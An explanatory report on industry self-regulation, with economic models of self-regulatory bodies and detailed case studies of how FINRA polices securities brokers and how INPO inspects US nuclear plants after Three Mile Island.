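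The case for self-regulation depends on how much government oversight would cost. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, found that self-regulation was good for society only if the regulator cared a great deal about firms' profits. But Van Koten and Ortmann object that this result rests on the unrealistic assumption that government oversight is free.

In the two-standards example, the club's expertise saves 3 per firm, because applying B costs 9 through the club and 12 through the government. Society gets this saving only if the club adopts B. If the club applies A, which involves too little inspection, society's total cost is 23.5, compared with 20.2 under the more expensive government inspectors.

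### Who gains and who loses

Large members usually gain the most because a damaged reputation would hurt them most, they can spread the cost of compliance over more sales, and the SRO needs their money. The SEC reported that one member paid about 47% of the transaction charges that the NSX, a US exchange, collected in 2003. The SEC warned that such dependence could discourage an SRO from enforcing rules against its most important members, or from writing rules that would disrupt their business.

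Small members pay more relative to their size for the same certificate or license, though it may be worth more to a firm that few customers have heard of. Regulation can still favor small firms, which Stigler observed have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. That advantage came from elected politicians, so small firms may not have it in an SRO that depends on large members' fees.

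Would-be entrants that can't meet the standard lose the most, at least where membership is compulsory. Some of them would have cheated or injured people, and the standard exists to keep those out. Others would have offered something cheaper or newer. Ogus notes that self-regulators tend to discourage experimentation, so part of the loss is new products that never reach customers.

Whether customers and third parties gain from a club depends on what it replaces. In Van Koten and Ortmann's example, customers gain 1 if nobody investigates and 7 if the SRO does as it likes. In the two-standards example, third parties lose 30 with no inspections and 15 under the lax club. In these examples, both groups do better with even a self-interested club than with no oversight. But if the club persuades the government not to impose standard B, third parties lose 15 instead of 6.

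Customers can also be worse off with a club than without one if they already had their own way to discipline brokers. In a later model, from *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), brokers also fear losing their reputations. An SRO's investigations can displace this pressure, which may benefit brokers at their customers' expense.

Self-regulation saves a government money and gives it access to expertise that it would struggle to hire. Ogus adds that politicians can take credit for protecting the public, while customers pay through higher prices and the cost never appears in the public accounts. In exchange, the government gives up some control and comes to depend on the industry for information.

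### When outsiders can expect protection

Outsiders are safest when members would bear much of the harm themselves. In the two-standards example, an accident costs the industry 110. If it cost the industry more than 200, the club would choose B without any threat, because the 3-point cut in risk would be worth more than the extra 6 that B costs. Courts could create that incentive by making firms pay more than 90 of the 300 that outsiders lose, or 30%. But firms or their insurers would have to be able to pay, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt them first.

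Where liability falls short, protection depends on a government that could plausibly take over. The threat works best when government regulation would cost firms more than the club's own, but not so much that it isn't worth imposing. If the government's version of B cost each firm more than 15.3, society would be better off leaving the club at A, and a club that knew this could ignore the threat. If the government could impose B for 9, as the club can, members would lose nothing by waiting for it to act. If the government's cost is 10, the club adopts B only if the chance of a takeover is above 73%, and at a cost of 15 the figure falls to 31%.

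The government must also be able to see what the club is doing. In DeMarzo's model, the government knows exactly how often the SRO investigates, but a real SRO could publish an impressive rulebook and enforce little of it. According to the SEC, a study it sponsored in the early 1960s found that SROs naturally tended to protect their members and that their regulatory work faltered without vigilant oversight.

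The outcome also depends on whose interests the government serves. In DeMarzo's model, the government wants only to help customers, so it has no reason to act for people who live near a plant. A government captured by the industry, in Stigler's sense, would be little threat to anyone. The threat of stricter inspections also doesn't protect excluded entrants, who need someone outside the club to review its admission rules.

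When customers move between markets, a club has more reason to police its own members, which can replace some government oversight. Gehrig and Jost imagine firms on separate islands, each with its own customers, some of whom later move to another island. Newcomers don't know the local firm and can judge it only by the club's name. If one member cheats, some of its customers will move and distrust members on other islands, so those members have a reason to catch and expel the cheat. This works best when monitoring is cheap, many customers move and there are few local markets. A club may still be slow to act. Switzerland's association of regional banks, founded in 1971, had no board to supervise its members until one of them failed in 1991 and damaged the reputation of the rest.

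Ogus suggests making SROs compete, so that customers can choose their preferred combination of price and protection. He assumes that customers have enough information to compare SROs. The SEC reported a worry that trading would instead move to the market with the lowest standards. Neighbors of a chemical plant would be worse off than investors, because the plant's owner would choose the inspectorate. An owner that paid only for the industry's losses would choose an inspectorate that applied standard A.

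## How does FINRA police brokers, and for whom?

Brokers can't simply quit FINRA when they dislike its rules, and the SEC can overrule it. Both should make FINRA stricter than it would otherwise be. But member firms fund FINRA and elect part of its board, so it may still favor them wherever the SEC isn't watching closely.

### From the 1934 Act to FINRA

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC but left stock exchanges to write and enforce most of their own rules. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped it would never need to use it, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group.

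Many brokers traded "over the counter", dealing directly with one another instead of on an exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations under SEC supervision, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered as one the next year. Joining was voluntary, but the Act let NASD forbid its members to offer outsiders better prices than they offered the general public. A broker that stayed out therefore had to buy from members at retail prices.

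Government control grew as self-regulation disappointed Congress. In 1975, Congress made more SRO rules and penalties subject to SEC approval or review, and gave the SEC more power to change the rules itself. Congress didn't generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, according to *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece.

NASD also owned a stock market, Nasdaq, which it launched in 1971 and sold between 2000 and 2006. In 2007, NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokers to form FINRA. The merger spared large firms from having two sets of examiners. NASD promised every member $35,000 if the merger went ahead, but small firms gave up a system in which each firm had an equal vote for the board. Small firms were the great majority of members, but they now elected three governors, the same number as large firms,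 while medium-sized firms elected one.

### Why brokers can't free-ride

Only brokers that belong to FINRA may do business with the public, so a broker can't benefit from investors' confidence in the industry while leaving its competitors to pay for oversight.

Firms can still leave FINRA by giving up brokerage. Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth* reports that 163 firms left in 2025 and 98 joined, bringing the total to 3,184, down from 3,394 in 2021. Some firms that give up brokerage can continue to manage or recommend investments as investment advisers, which the SEC or the states oversee directly, without an SRO.

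Compulsory membership also weakens a check on FINRA. Firms can't simply resign if it spends too much or makes pointless rules, as they could from a voluntary club, so they have to complain, vote in board elections or lobby the SEC and Congress.

### Money, staff and the board

FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of about $1.62 billion, after rebates to members.

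| Source of income | 2026 budget | What the payment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory fees | $1,089 million | A firm's revenue, trading volume and number of brokers |
| User fees | $420 million | Use of services such as registration, qualification exams and arbitration |
| Contracts | $114 million | Work for stock exchanges and other regulators |

FINRA budgeted operating expenses of $1.22 billion for 2026, about 10% less than for 2025. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows that its staff fell from about 4,200 to 3,700 during 2025, largely because of voluntary buyouts. The regulatory and user fees it collected that year, after rebates, came to about 0.18% of its members' combined revenue of $776.8 billion. Its reserve of about $2.3 billion, which began with the sale of Nasdaq, gives it some protection if members resist paying more.

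FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget and says it doesn't consider them when setting staff pay. This limits the temptation to fine firms to raise money. Members still benefit somewhat, because fines pay for projects that fees or reserves might otherwise have to cover. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $84.9 million of eligible spending, of which fines covered $74.2 million. Most of the spending went to technology for FINRA and the industry, while $9 million went to helping members comply with the rules and $4.8 million to educating investors.

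In June 2026, FINRA's board had 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. Public governors may have worked for a broker in the past, and the 12 included a former chief financial officer of Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, both large brokerage groups. Only public governors sit on the committee that oversees FINRA's executive pay, which the committee compares mainly with pay at financial companies. The chief executive, Robert Cook, received a salary of $1.1 million and a bonus of $2.51 million in 2026.

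### How a rule is made

A FINRA rule usually goes through these steps:

1. Staff draft a proposal and consult committees of member firms, including separate committees for small and large firms.
2. The board decides whether to go ahead. It can first ask for public comments, typically for one to two months.
3. Staff may revise the proposal and return it to the board. FINRA's *The "What to Expect" Webcast Series* says that comments have sometimes persuaded it to abandon a rule.
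4. FINRA files the proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.
5. The SEC must approve the rule if it is consistent with the Exchange Act. It initially has 45 days from publication, but it can take up to 240 days if it opens formal proceedings.
6. FINRA publishes the final text and the date when the rule takes effect.

Some changes, including many to members' fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. For an ordinary rule, members have at least two chances to shape the text before the SEC publishes it. This helps FINRA spot unworkable rules but also gives members an advantage over investors, who seldom have staff to follow the process.

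In April 2025, FINRA began FINRA Forward, a review of its rules that aims to remove "unnecessary burdens" on members. It completed more than 30 updates to rules and guidance that year. In September, its board approved changes to its restrictions on frequent day traders, who had to keep at least $25,000 in their accounts. In December, FINRA (2025) announced proposals on sending documents electronically and protecting customers from financial exploitation.

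Several changes in 2026 reduced firms' duties or gave them more freedom:

- Brokerages no longer have to monitor unrelated side jobs, such as driving for Uber or bartending, under a new rule described by Shaw (2026), in *SEC warns new outside activity rule isn't a free-for-all*.
- After a pilot program of almost two years, FINRA moved to let firms permanently inspect brokers' home offices remotely, according to Shaw's *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages* (2026).
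- In October, the SEC approved an amendment that lets brokers show customers projected returns in more circumstances. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Just Let Brokers Put a Target Return in Writing*, points out that the final version dropped three explicit safeguards and calls the change "half right and half sloppy".

Loosening a rule doesn't always hurt investors. A firm that checks whether its brokers tend bar on weekends is spending money on something that rarely affects customers. Letting brokers show customers projected returns is riskier, because most customers can't tell a reasonable forecast from a sales pitch. SEC approval of looser rules is also less reassuring when the agency favors deregulation.

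### How a firm is examined

FINRA carried out 970 risk-based examinations of member firms in 2025. At that rate, it would examine the average firm about once every three years, but it visits riskier firms more often. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns.

The examiners, who are FINRA employees, ask the firm for records, interview its staff and test samples of its trades and accounts. Members and their brokers must provide documents and testimony when FINRA demands them, and FINRA can bar a broker who refuses. The examiners then discuss their findings with the firm and send it a report. Minor problems usually end with a promise to fix them or a written caution, while serious ones go to the enforcement staff.

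Investment advisers, unlike brokers, have no SRO. The SEC examined about 15% of its registered advisers in fiscal year 2022, roughly half the rate at which FINRA examined brokers in 2025. This suggests that industry funding can pay for more frequent inspections than Congress has been willing to fund. It doesn't prove that FINRA's oversight is better, because examinations can differ greatly in depth.

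### From complaint to penalty

A disciplinary case can start with an examination, a tip, an unusual trading pattern or one of the roughly 15,000 investor complaints FINRA receives each year. Investigators collect evidence and normally warn the firm or broker before recommending charges, so that the accused can respond. Most cases settle, with the accused accepting a penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

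If the case doesn't settle, the enforcement staff file a formal complaint. The case then goes to a panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The panel can dismiss the charges or impose a fine, a suspension, a bar on an individual or the expulsion of a firm. Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has industry and non-industry members. A firm or broker that loses there can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. After a 2024 court ruling in a case brought by Alpine Securities, FINRA changed its rules on expulsions that take effect before the SEC has reviewed them.

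A person can't avoid this process by declining to register. In June 2026, a federal appeals court rejected that argument from a brokerage's founder and main owner, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026).

In 2025, FINRA barred 187 people and suspended 235. It suspended four firms and expelled one. It also ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers and referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. The small number of expulsions could mean that the threat deters misconduct, since few firms would risk losing their whole business. It could also mean that expulsion is too drastic to use against a large firm, because millions of customers would have to move their accounts.

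FINRA brought 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, according to an annual analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, summarized in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The number of fines of at least $1 million fell from 15 to 10, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Total fines, including profits that wrongdoers had to give up, still rose by $11.6 million to $77.6 million. Without a single $26 million fine against the trading app Robinhood, the total would have fallen to about $52 million.

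Fewer cases could mean better behavior, weaker enforcement or more problems settled informally. FINRA has expanded a program that helps firms fix potential problems before a formal review. It also commissioned an outside review of its enforcement. The recommendations could give firms more chances to defend themselves early and make it easier for them to get credit for cooperating, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*.

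### The Nasdaq scandal

The clearest case of FINRA's predecessor favoring its members involved the prices of Nasdaq stocks. Dealers called market makers quoted one price to buy each stock and a higher price to sell it. The gap, or spread, was their gross profit. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so competing dealers should often have narrowed the spread to 12.5 cents.

In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of the 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks they studied. This kept the spread at 25 cents or more, which could cost an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares an extra $125. Soon after newspapers covered the finding, dealers began to use odd eighths for several leading stocks, including Microsoft, and spreads on those stocks fell by about half. The cost of dealing does not easily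 explain such a sudden change.

The SEC censured NASD in August 1996 after finding that it had failed to investigate the pricing convention properly and that market makers had too much influence over its regulatory work. NASD had also pursued firms whose customers used an automated system to trade quickly against the market makers' quotes, and the market makers had urged it to do so. The economic models predict this pattern of lenient policing for established members and strict treatment for firms that threaten their profits.

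NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on surveillance and enforcement over five years. It also accepted 14 undertakings, including greater public representation in its governance, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The SEC intervened forcefully, but only after two academics had drawn attention to a pattern visible in public price data.

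### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA's two best-known failures came soon after it was founded. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran a brokerage that NASD and FINRA examined regularly. The same company housed a fraudulent investment business, which collapsed in December 2008. It had reported about $65 billion in customer accounts, almost all of it fictitious. Two months later, the SEC accused Allen Stanford of fraud. Brokers at his firm, a FINRA member, had helped sell about $7 billion in certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua.

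FINRA's board appointed a special committee to review both cases. In its 2009 report, the committee noted that Madoff's fraud took place in his advisory business, over which FINRA had no authority, but concluded that examiners had come across suspicious facts and should have pursued them.

The Stanford findings were worse. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned FINRA's predecessor that the certificates might be fraudulent. Staff doubted that they had the power to act, because the certificates might not count as securities. In 2007, FINRA fined Stanford's firm $10,000 over misleading sales material for the certificates. The committee recommended better training, a specialist fraud unit and wider legal authority, and FINRA later set up the unit.

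These failures are weaker evidence of industry favoritism than the Nasdaq case. The SEC had also received warnings about both men and failed to stop them, even though it had clear authority over Madoff's advisory business. Poor fraud detection and divided responsibility explain much of what went wrong. But the cases show that regular examinations can give customers false comfort when examiners check only part of a business.

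### Brokers with a record

The best evidence on everyday misconduct comes from *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru. They used FINRA's public records to follow about 1.2 million people who worked as registered brokers at some point between 2005 and 2015. They counted six of the 23 types of disclosure in the records as misconduct, including customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award, regulatory penalties, and departures from a firm after allegations of wrongdoing.

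About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. They were still much more likely to do so when Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm in the same county in the same year, to account for the possibility that some products or places generate more complaints.

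About half of advisers kept their jobs after misconduct, and 44% of those who lost them found another job in the industry within a year, so roughly 70% were still in the industry a year later. Those who moved tended to join firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. Misconduct was also more common in counties with many elderly or less educated residents, which suggests that some firms specialize in customers who are unlikely to check an adviser's record.

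A settlement doesn't prove that an adviser did anything wrong, since firms sometimes pay to end a weak claim. The records also miss misconduct that nobody reported. But if most entries were meaningless, they would not predict future misconduct so well. The study suggests that FINRA is better at recording misconduct than at removing the people responsible. It doesn't compare FINRA with a government agency, so it can't show whether an agency would remove more of them.

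### Which parts serve outsiders?

BrokerCheck is the FINRA service that most clearly helps people outside the industry. It is a free website where anyone can look up a broker's employment history, customer disputes and penalties. Federal law requires FINRA to make such information available. Members pay for this public good, though honest brokers also gain when customers avoid dishonest ones.

Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase customer complaints from these records. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers whose requests succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The process therefore removed information that customers could have used. FINRA tightened the rules in 2023, and most requests now need unanimous approval from three arbitrators.

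FINRA also runs the main forum where customers seek compensation from brokers. Arbitration can be cheaper and faster than a lawsuit, and FINRA offers hearings in every state. But most brokers' contracts require customers to use it, and so to give up a jury trial and most rights of appeal. Customers who win may also never be paid if the firm has gone out of business. Arbitration therefore helps customers with small claims, but the industry benefits more from it when a customer's case might have persuaded a jury.

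Market surveillance protects anyone who trades. FINRA's computers process an average of 885 billion market events a day and monitor trading across 35 stock and options exchanges. A single broker or exchange would see only part of a manipulation scheme that used several markets. Members also benefit, because they trade themselves and because investors trade more in markets they trust.

Other services are mainly for members. In 2025, FINRA sent firms 240,000 report cards on 35 compliance topics and identified more than 550 websites that impersonated brokers or their firms. Qualification exams protect customers from brokers who don't know the basics, but they also make it harder to enter the business.

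### Too weak or too powerful?

FINRA's critics disagree about what is wrong with it, but some think it is too lenient. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn 2026) cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's repeated criticism that FINRA puts brokers ahead of small investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply fully. The fines in 2025 equaled about 0.01% of the industry's revenue, but that figure alone doesn't prove Bennett right because it doesn't show whether a fine exceeds the profit from the violation.

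Kahn also reports on FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA didn't apply the label to any firm in the first year, though SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG, which advises on securities lawsuits, used only public information, so FINRA may have had reasons that SLCG couldn't see.

Small firms more often complain that FINRA asks too much of them. Fixed compliance costs burden them most, and FINRA charges firms with more brokers a lower annual fee per broker. FINRA has tried to address some of these complaints. Its US$100 million rebate to members covered the full minimum annual fee of $1,200, according to Barnes (2026) in *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*. In July 2026, members elected the head of ACI Capital Markets to one of the small-firm seats on the board, as Randall (2026)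 reports in *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*. The number of brokerages has been falling, which is consistent with the complaint, but mergers and technology costs could also explain the decline.

Abolitionists object to giving a private body this much power. The Heritage Foundation's 2017 paper argued that FINRA lacked the transparency and legal safeguards expected of a government regulator. *Mandate for Leadership* (2023), the foundation's policy plan for a Republican president, proposed abolishing FINRA and moving its work to the SEC. In 2025, the Washington Examiner published a similar argument that called SROs an "administrative state inside the administrative state". A merger would end the industry's seats on the board, but large firms would still exert political pressure. The SEC would also need thousands more staff and a way to pay them.

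FINRA replies that it costs taxpayers nothing, draws on its members' expertise and answers to the SEC, which examines its budget, governance and regulatory work. FINRA also argues that it has controlled its costs, which grew by 41% between 2013 and 2023 while its members' expenses grew by 129%. The comparison is only a rough test of efficiency, because members' spending also grew with their business.

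The dispute over whom FINRA serves now includes who sits on its board. In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. The board would shrink to between 13 and 20 members, and both industry and public governors could serve up to nine consecutive years instead of six. The audit committee would keep its public majority. According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA argues that the conflict of interest behind the 1996 safeguards no longer exists because it sold Nasdaq long ago, and that professional staff and independent panels decide disciplinary cases.

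The sale removed FINRA's interest in promoting a stock market it owned. But the SEC had also objected to members' influence over how NASD policed them, and members still gain from lenient policing. Under the proposal, industry governors could hold a majority on the finance, nominations and regulatory policy committees, so they could influence budgets, the choice of future governors and new rules without interfering in any individual case.

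## How does INPO inspect nuclear plants, and did it make them safer?

INPO can only tell chief executives what is wrong with their plants and, if they don't respond, ask others to put pressure on them. It can't fine a utility or close its reactor, whereas FINRA can put a broker out of business. US plants have become much more reliable since INPO began inspecting them, but federal rules, experience and new owners probably helped too.

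### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from one of its reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake after a similar valve failure. Their reactor was running at low power and its core did not melt, but nobody made sure that operators elsewhere learned from the mistake.

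President Carter appointed a 12-member commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. The utilities founded INPO the same year. According to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026), they did so without federal direction, and the commission then suggested that INPO could set standards and evaluate plants. INPO's own account, in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, attributes the utilities' decision partly to the commission.

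INPO's board consists mainly of chief executives from the companies it inspects. A separate council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry advises the board. About 375 people work at INPO, including utility employees on loan, who make up roughly a third of its technical staff.

The NRC checks whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO measures it against standards it writes with its members, which often go further. For example, some plants had small leaks from the metal tubes that hold their fuel. The leaks were well within the NRC's limits, but the industry set a goal in 2005 of eliminating them, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). An industry group can be stricter than the government when its members expect to benefit, and a plant with reliable equipment sells more electricity.

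### Inside an evaluation

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years, alternating between a large peer review and a smaller site visit. The peer reviews follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

A peer review team usually has 18 to 25 members, including specialists from other utilities. Before the visit, INPO studies the plant's data and may send observers during a busy period, such as a refueling shutdown. At the plant, the team reviews operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry, training, emergency planning, fire protection and worker safety. It spends much of its time watching people work. The evaluators also watch control room crews handle simulated emergencies.

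The smaller visit starts with a core team of four, and INPO adds people if the plant has been performing poorly. Evaluations have varied in length as INPO has changed their format. USA Communications' *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a three-week trial. The full team spent the first week at the Minnesota plant and the second in Atlanta, where it reviewed its material and began its report. A smaller group returned to the plant in the third week to check the findings.

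For each serious weakness, the team describes the problem and its causes. It presents the results to the utility's chief executive at a closing meeting, where it may also share concerns it can't yet prove. The plant must then commit to specific corrections, and the next team checks whether they worked.

The chief executive also receives an overall score from 1 (excellent) to 5. INPO defines a 5 as performance at which the margin of safety is "substantially reduced". The scores grew out of a 1983 meeting of chief executives, for which INPO compared the plants. By 2007, no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade. The number of plants scoring 1 or 2 had stayed about the same, but INPO had raised its standards, so the scores are a poor guide to how safety has changed.

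Between visits, each INPO monitoring leader follows about six plants and sends their managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO sorts the plants by how much attention they need. Just under 70% were in the category that needs the least, an INPO executive told Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. The NRC placed 90 of 95 US reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. INPO's figure includes some foreign plants and the two systems measure different things, but the gap suggests that INPO is harder to satisfy.

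### Training and event reports

INPO comes closest to having official power in its oversight of training. Federal rules require plants to train their workers systematically, and the NRC accepts accreditation through INPO as a way to comply. INPO's staff evaluate the training programs, but a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. Five people hear each case, and at least three must come from outside the utilities. They can put a program on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Accreditation normally comes up for renewal every six years.

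The board sometimes finds fault. In 2006, it renewed 148 of the 160 programs it considered and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation for six months. Both plants improved their programs and regained full accreditation.

INPO's event reports are meant to prevent a repeat of the failure to pass on what happened at Davis-Besse in 1977. Members must tell INPO about equipment failures and human errors, within six business days in the most urgent cases. INPO looks for patterns in what they submit and sends out its own reports at four levels of importance. Only the top two levels contain recommendations. Members must act on these, and evaluators check at the next visit that they have.

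In one case, a plant found damage to a cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, which supplies power if the grid fails. Other plants could then inspect their own generators before they broke down. In another case, evaluators checking a plant's response to an earlier report found a transformer that would probably have failed catastrophically.

### Why utilities listen

INPO's chief executive normally raises a problem with the utility's chief executive before INPO goes to the utility's board or suspends the utility's membership. The utility may also have to explain itself to INPO's board, which includes chief executives of other utilities. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

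Peer pressure was especially direct in INPO's early years. At annual meetings, INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how each company's plants had scored, according to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO's first decade. In its published accounts, INPO mentions only that it gives each chief executive the score in private.

Members also have financial reasons to perform well. INPO's findings affect their premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and a suspended member could struggle to get insurance at all. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown also costs about $10 million, INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho.

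The NRC backs up INPO's oversight with its power to order a plant to close. If INPO finds a violation that a utility must report by law, it tells the utility's managers first. If they don't report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of all these pressures in the 1980s. Much of this account comes from a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent in January 1988 to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant. The company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

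As early as December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the company's top two executives that managers tolerated low standards. INPO returned ahead of schedule a year later and gave the plant a rating of 5. According to Three Mile Island Alert, a watchdog group that compiled a history of the plant from press reports, the team listed 431 shortcomings. Pate thought the executives were so defensive at the closing meeting that he sent the chief executive a special letter. In April 1986, he met with them privately about an error with the reactor's control rods. Similar errors had already happened at other plants, but the plant hadn't trained its operators to avoid them.

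The NRC was worried too, and its chairman met privately with the chief executive that November. INPO had just evaluated the plant again and raised its score to 4.

In late 1986, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers found operators asleep on duty. After complaining to the company's managers without result, the engineers went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on March 31, 1987. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

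The company's own investigation produced allegations that almost every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point. Witnesses also described video games, rubber band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The company refused to let INPO see this material until Pate insisted that a safety organization had a right to the facts.

By then, INPO thought the main problem was at headquarters. The company had replaced or disciplined people at the plant but, as far as Pate could tell, nobody in the corporate office. In September 1987, INPO gave the plant another 5. When an INPO team presented a further review in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why the team was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

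In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and predicted that the same managers would not fix it. He asked the company to give copies to its insurer and to the other utilities that owned shares in the plant, and to make the letter available to senior NRC officials. It soon became public. Austin resigned on February 3, and the chief executive retired in April. In July, the co-owners sued the company for their losses. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, after a shutdown that cost an estimated $250 million to $300 million. The NRC had also proposed a fine of $1.25 million, far less than the shutdown cost.

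INPO diagnosed the problem more than two years before the shutdown, but the plant kept running for almost 15 months after its first rating of 5. Private warnings failed to change the company's management, even when the NRC gave them too. Contractors exposed the worst behavior, probably because operators are unlikely to sleep on duty while inspectors are watching. INPO had far more influence once the reactors were shut down and its criticism had reached the company's directors, partners and regulator. Rees also concluded that INPO relied on the NRC's power to punish.

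### Does secrecy buy candor?

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential because it depends on plant workers to speak frankly. Engineers will be more careful about what they admit if they expect their words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Managers may also hesitate to tell rivals about a near miss if the news could frighten investors. Members therefore agree to use INPO's information only to improve their plants, and to keep it out of litigation where they can.

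The NRC can see some of this material, but the public can't necessarily get it from the NRC. In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, an antinuclear group connected with Ralph Nader, used the Freedom of Information Act to request event reports that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. A federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992, holding that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily if the company wouldn't normally release it to the public. If the group had won, INPO could have responded by giving the NRC less information.

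INPO's secrecy prevents people outside the industry from judging the plants or INPO itself. Families near Peach Bottom had no official way to learn in January 1986 that the plant had received the lowest possible score. In September 1988, Pennsylvania's governor ordered Philadelphia Electric and INPO to release their files, but the company appealed. The state gained access to confidential material only through a settlement the following February, two months before the plant restarted.

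Secrecy also lets companies choose which scores to publicize. The electrical workers' union IBEW celebrated when Arkansas Nuclear One's score improved from 3 to 1, but a company would have little reason to announce that a plant's score had gotten worse.

The argument that confidentiality encourages candor is stronger for interviews and event reports than for the overall score, which INPO could publish without revealing who said what. But publishing it would give utilities more reason to hide problems from evaluators and argue over every score, and evaluators might become reluctant to give a 5, the worst score. FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, but it can compel brokers to provide evidence, so it depends less on their goodwill.

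### The safety record

INPO's own figures show large improvements since the early 1980s.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible output that a typical plant produced | 63% | Above 91% | Above 93%* |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | 6 | None at most plants | Rose early in the year after two years of record lows |
| Workers' total radiation dose | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level | Near a record low |
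| Rate of workplace accidents | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level | Near a record low |

*The 2024 figure is a slightly different measure, which leaves out losses beyond the plant managers' control.

These figures count relatively common problems, while the public mostly worries about a catastrophe. The two are probably related, because each emergency shutdown tests safety equipment and operators. But a plant could run smoothly for years while a serious defect developed unnoticed.

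No US plant has had another accident like Three Mile Island, but this is only weak evidence that INPO made plants safer. About 100 reactors running for 45 years adds up to roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If a serious accident happened on average once every 5,000 reactor-years, there would be a 41% chance of seeing none in that time. If the risk were half as great, the chance would be 64%. Both chances are high enough that the lack of accidents can't show whether INPO halved the risk.

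### How much credit does INPO deserve?

Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-member plants in the country to compare with the members. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required better control rooms, emergency procedures and training. Operators gained experience, and companies replaced unreliable equipment. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), NEI, the industry's lobby group, credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a shift toward rules that focus on the greatest risks.

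The timing of the improvement doesn't show whether INPO caused it. According to federal statistics, average output rose from 56% of capacity in 1980 to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, so most of the gain came after INPO had been working for a decade. INPO's training and event reports may have taken years to have an effect, but so may the NRC's new rules, which initially kept some plants shut for long periods while their operators made changes.

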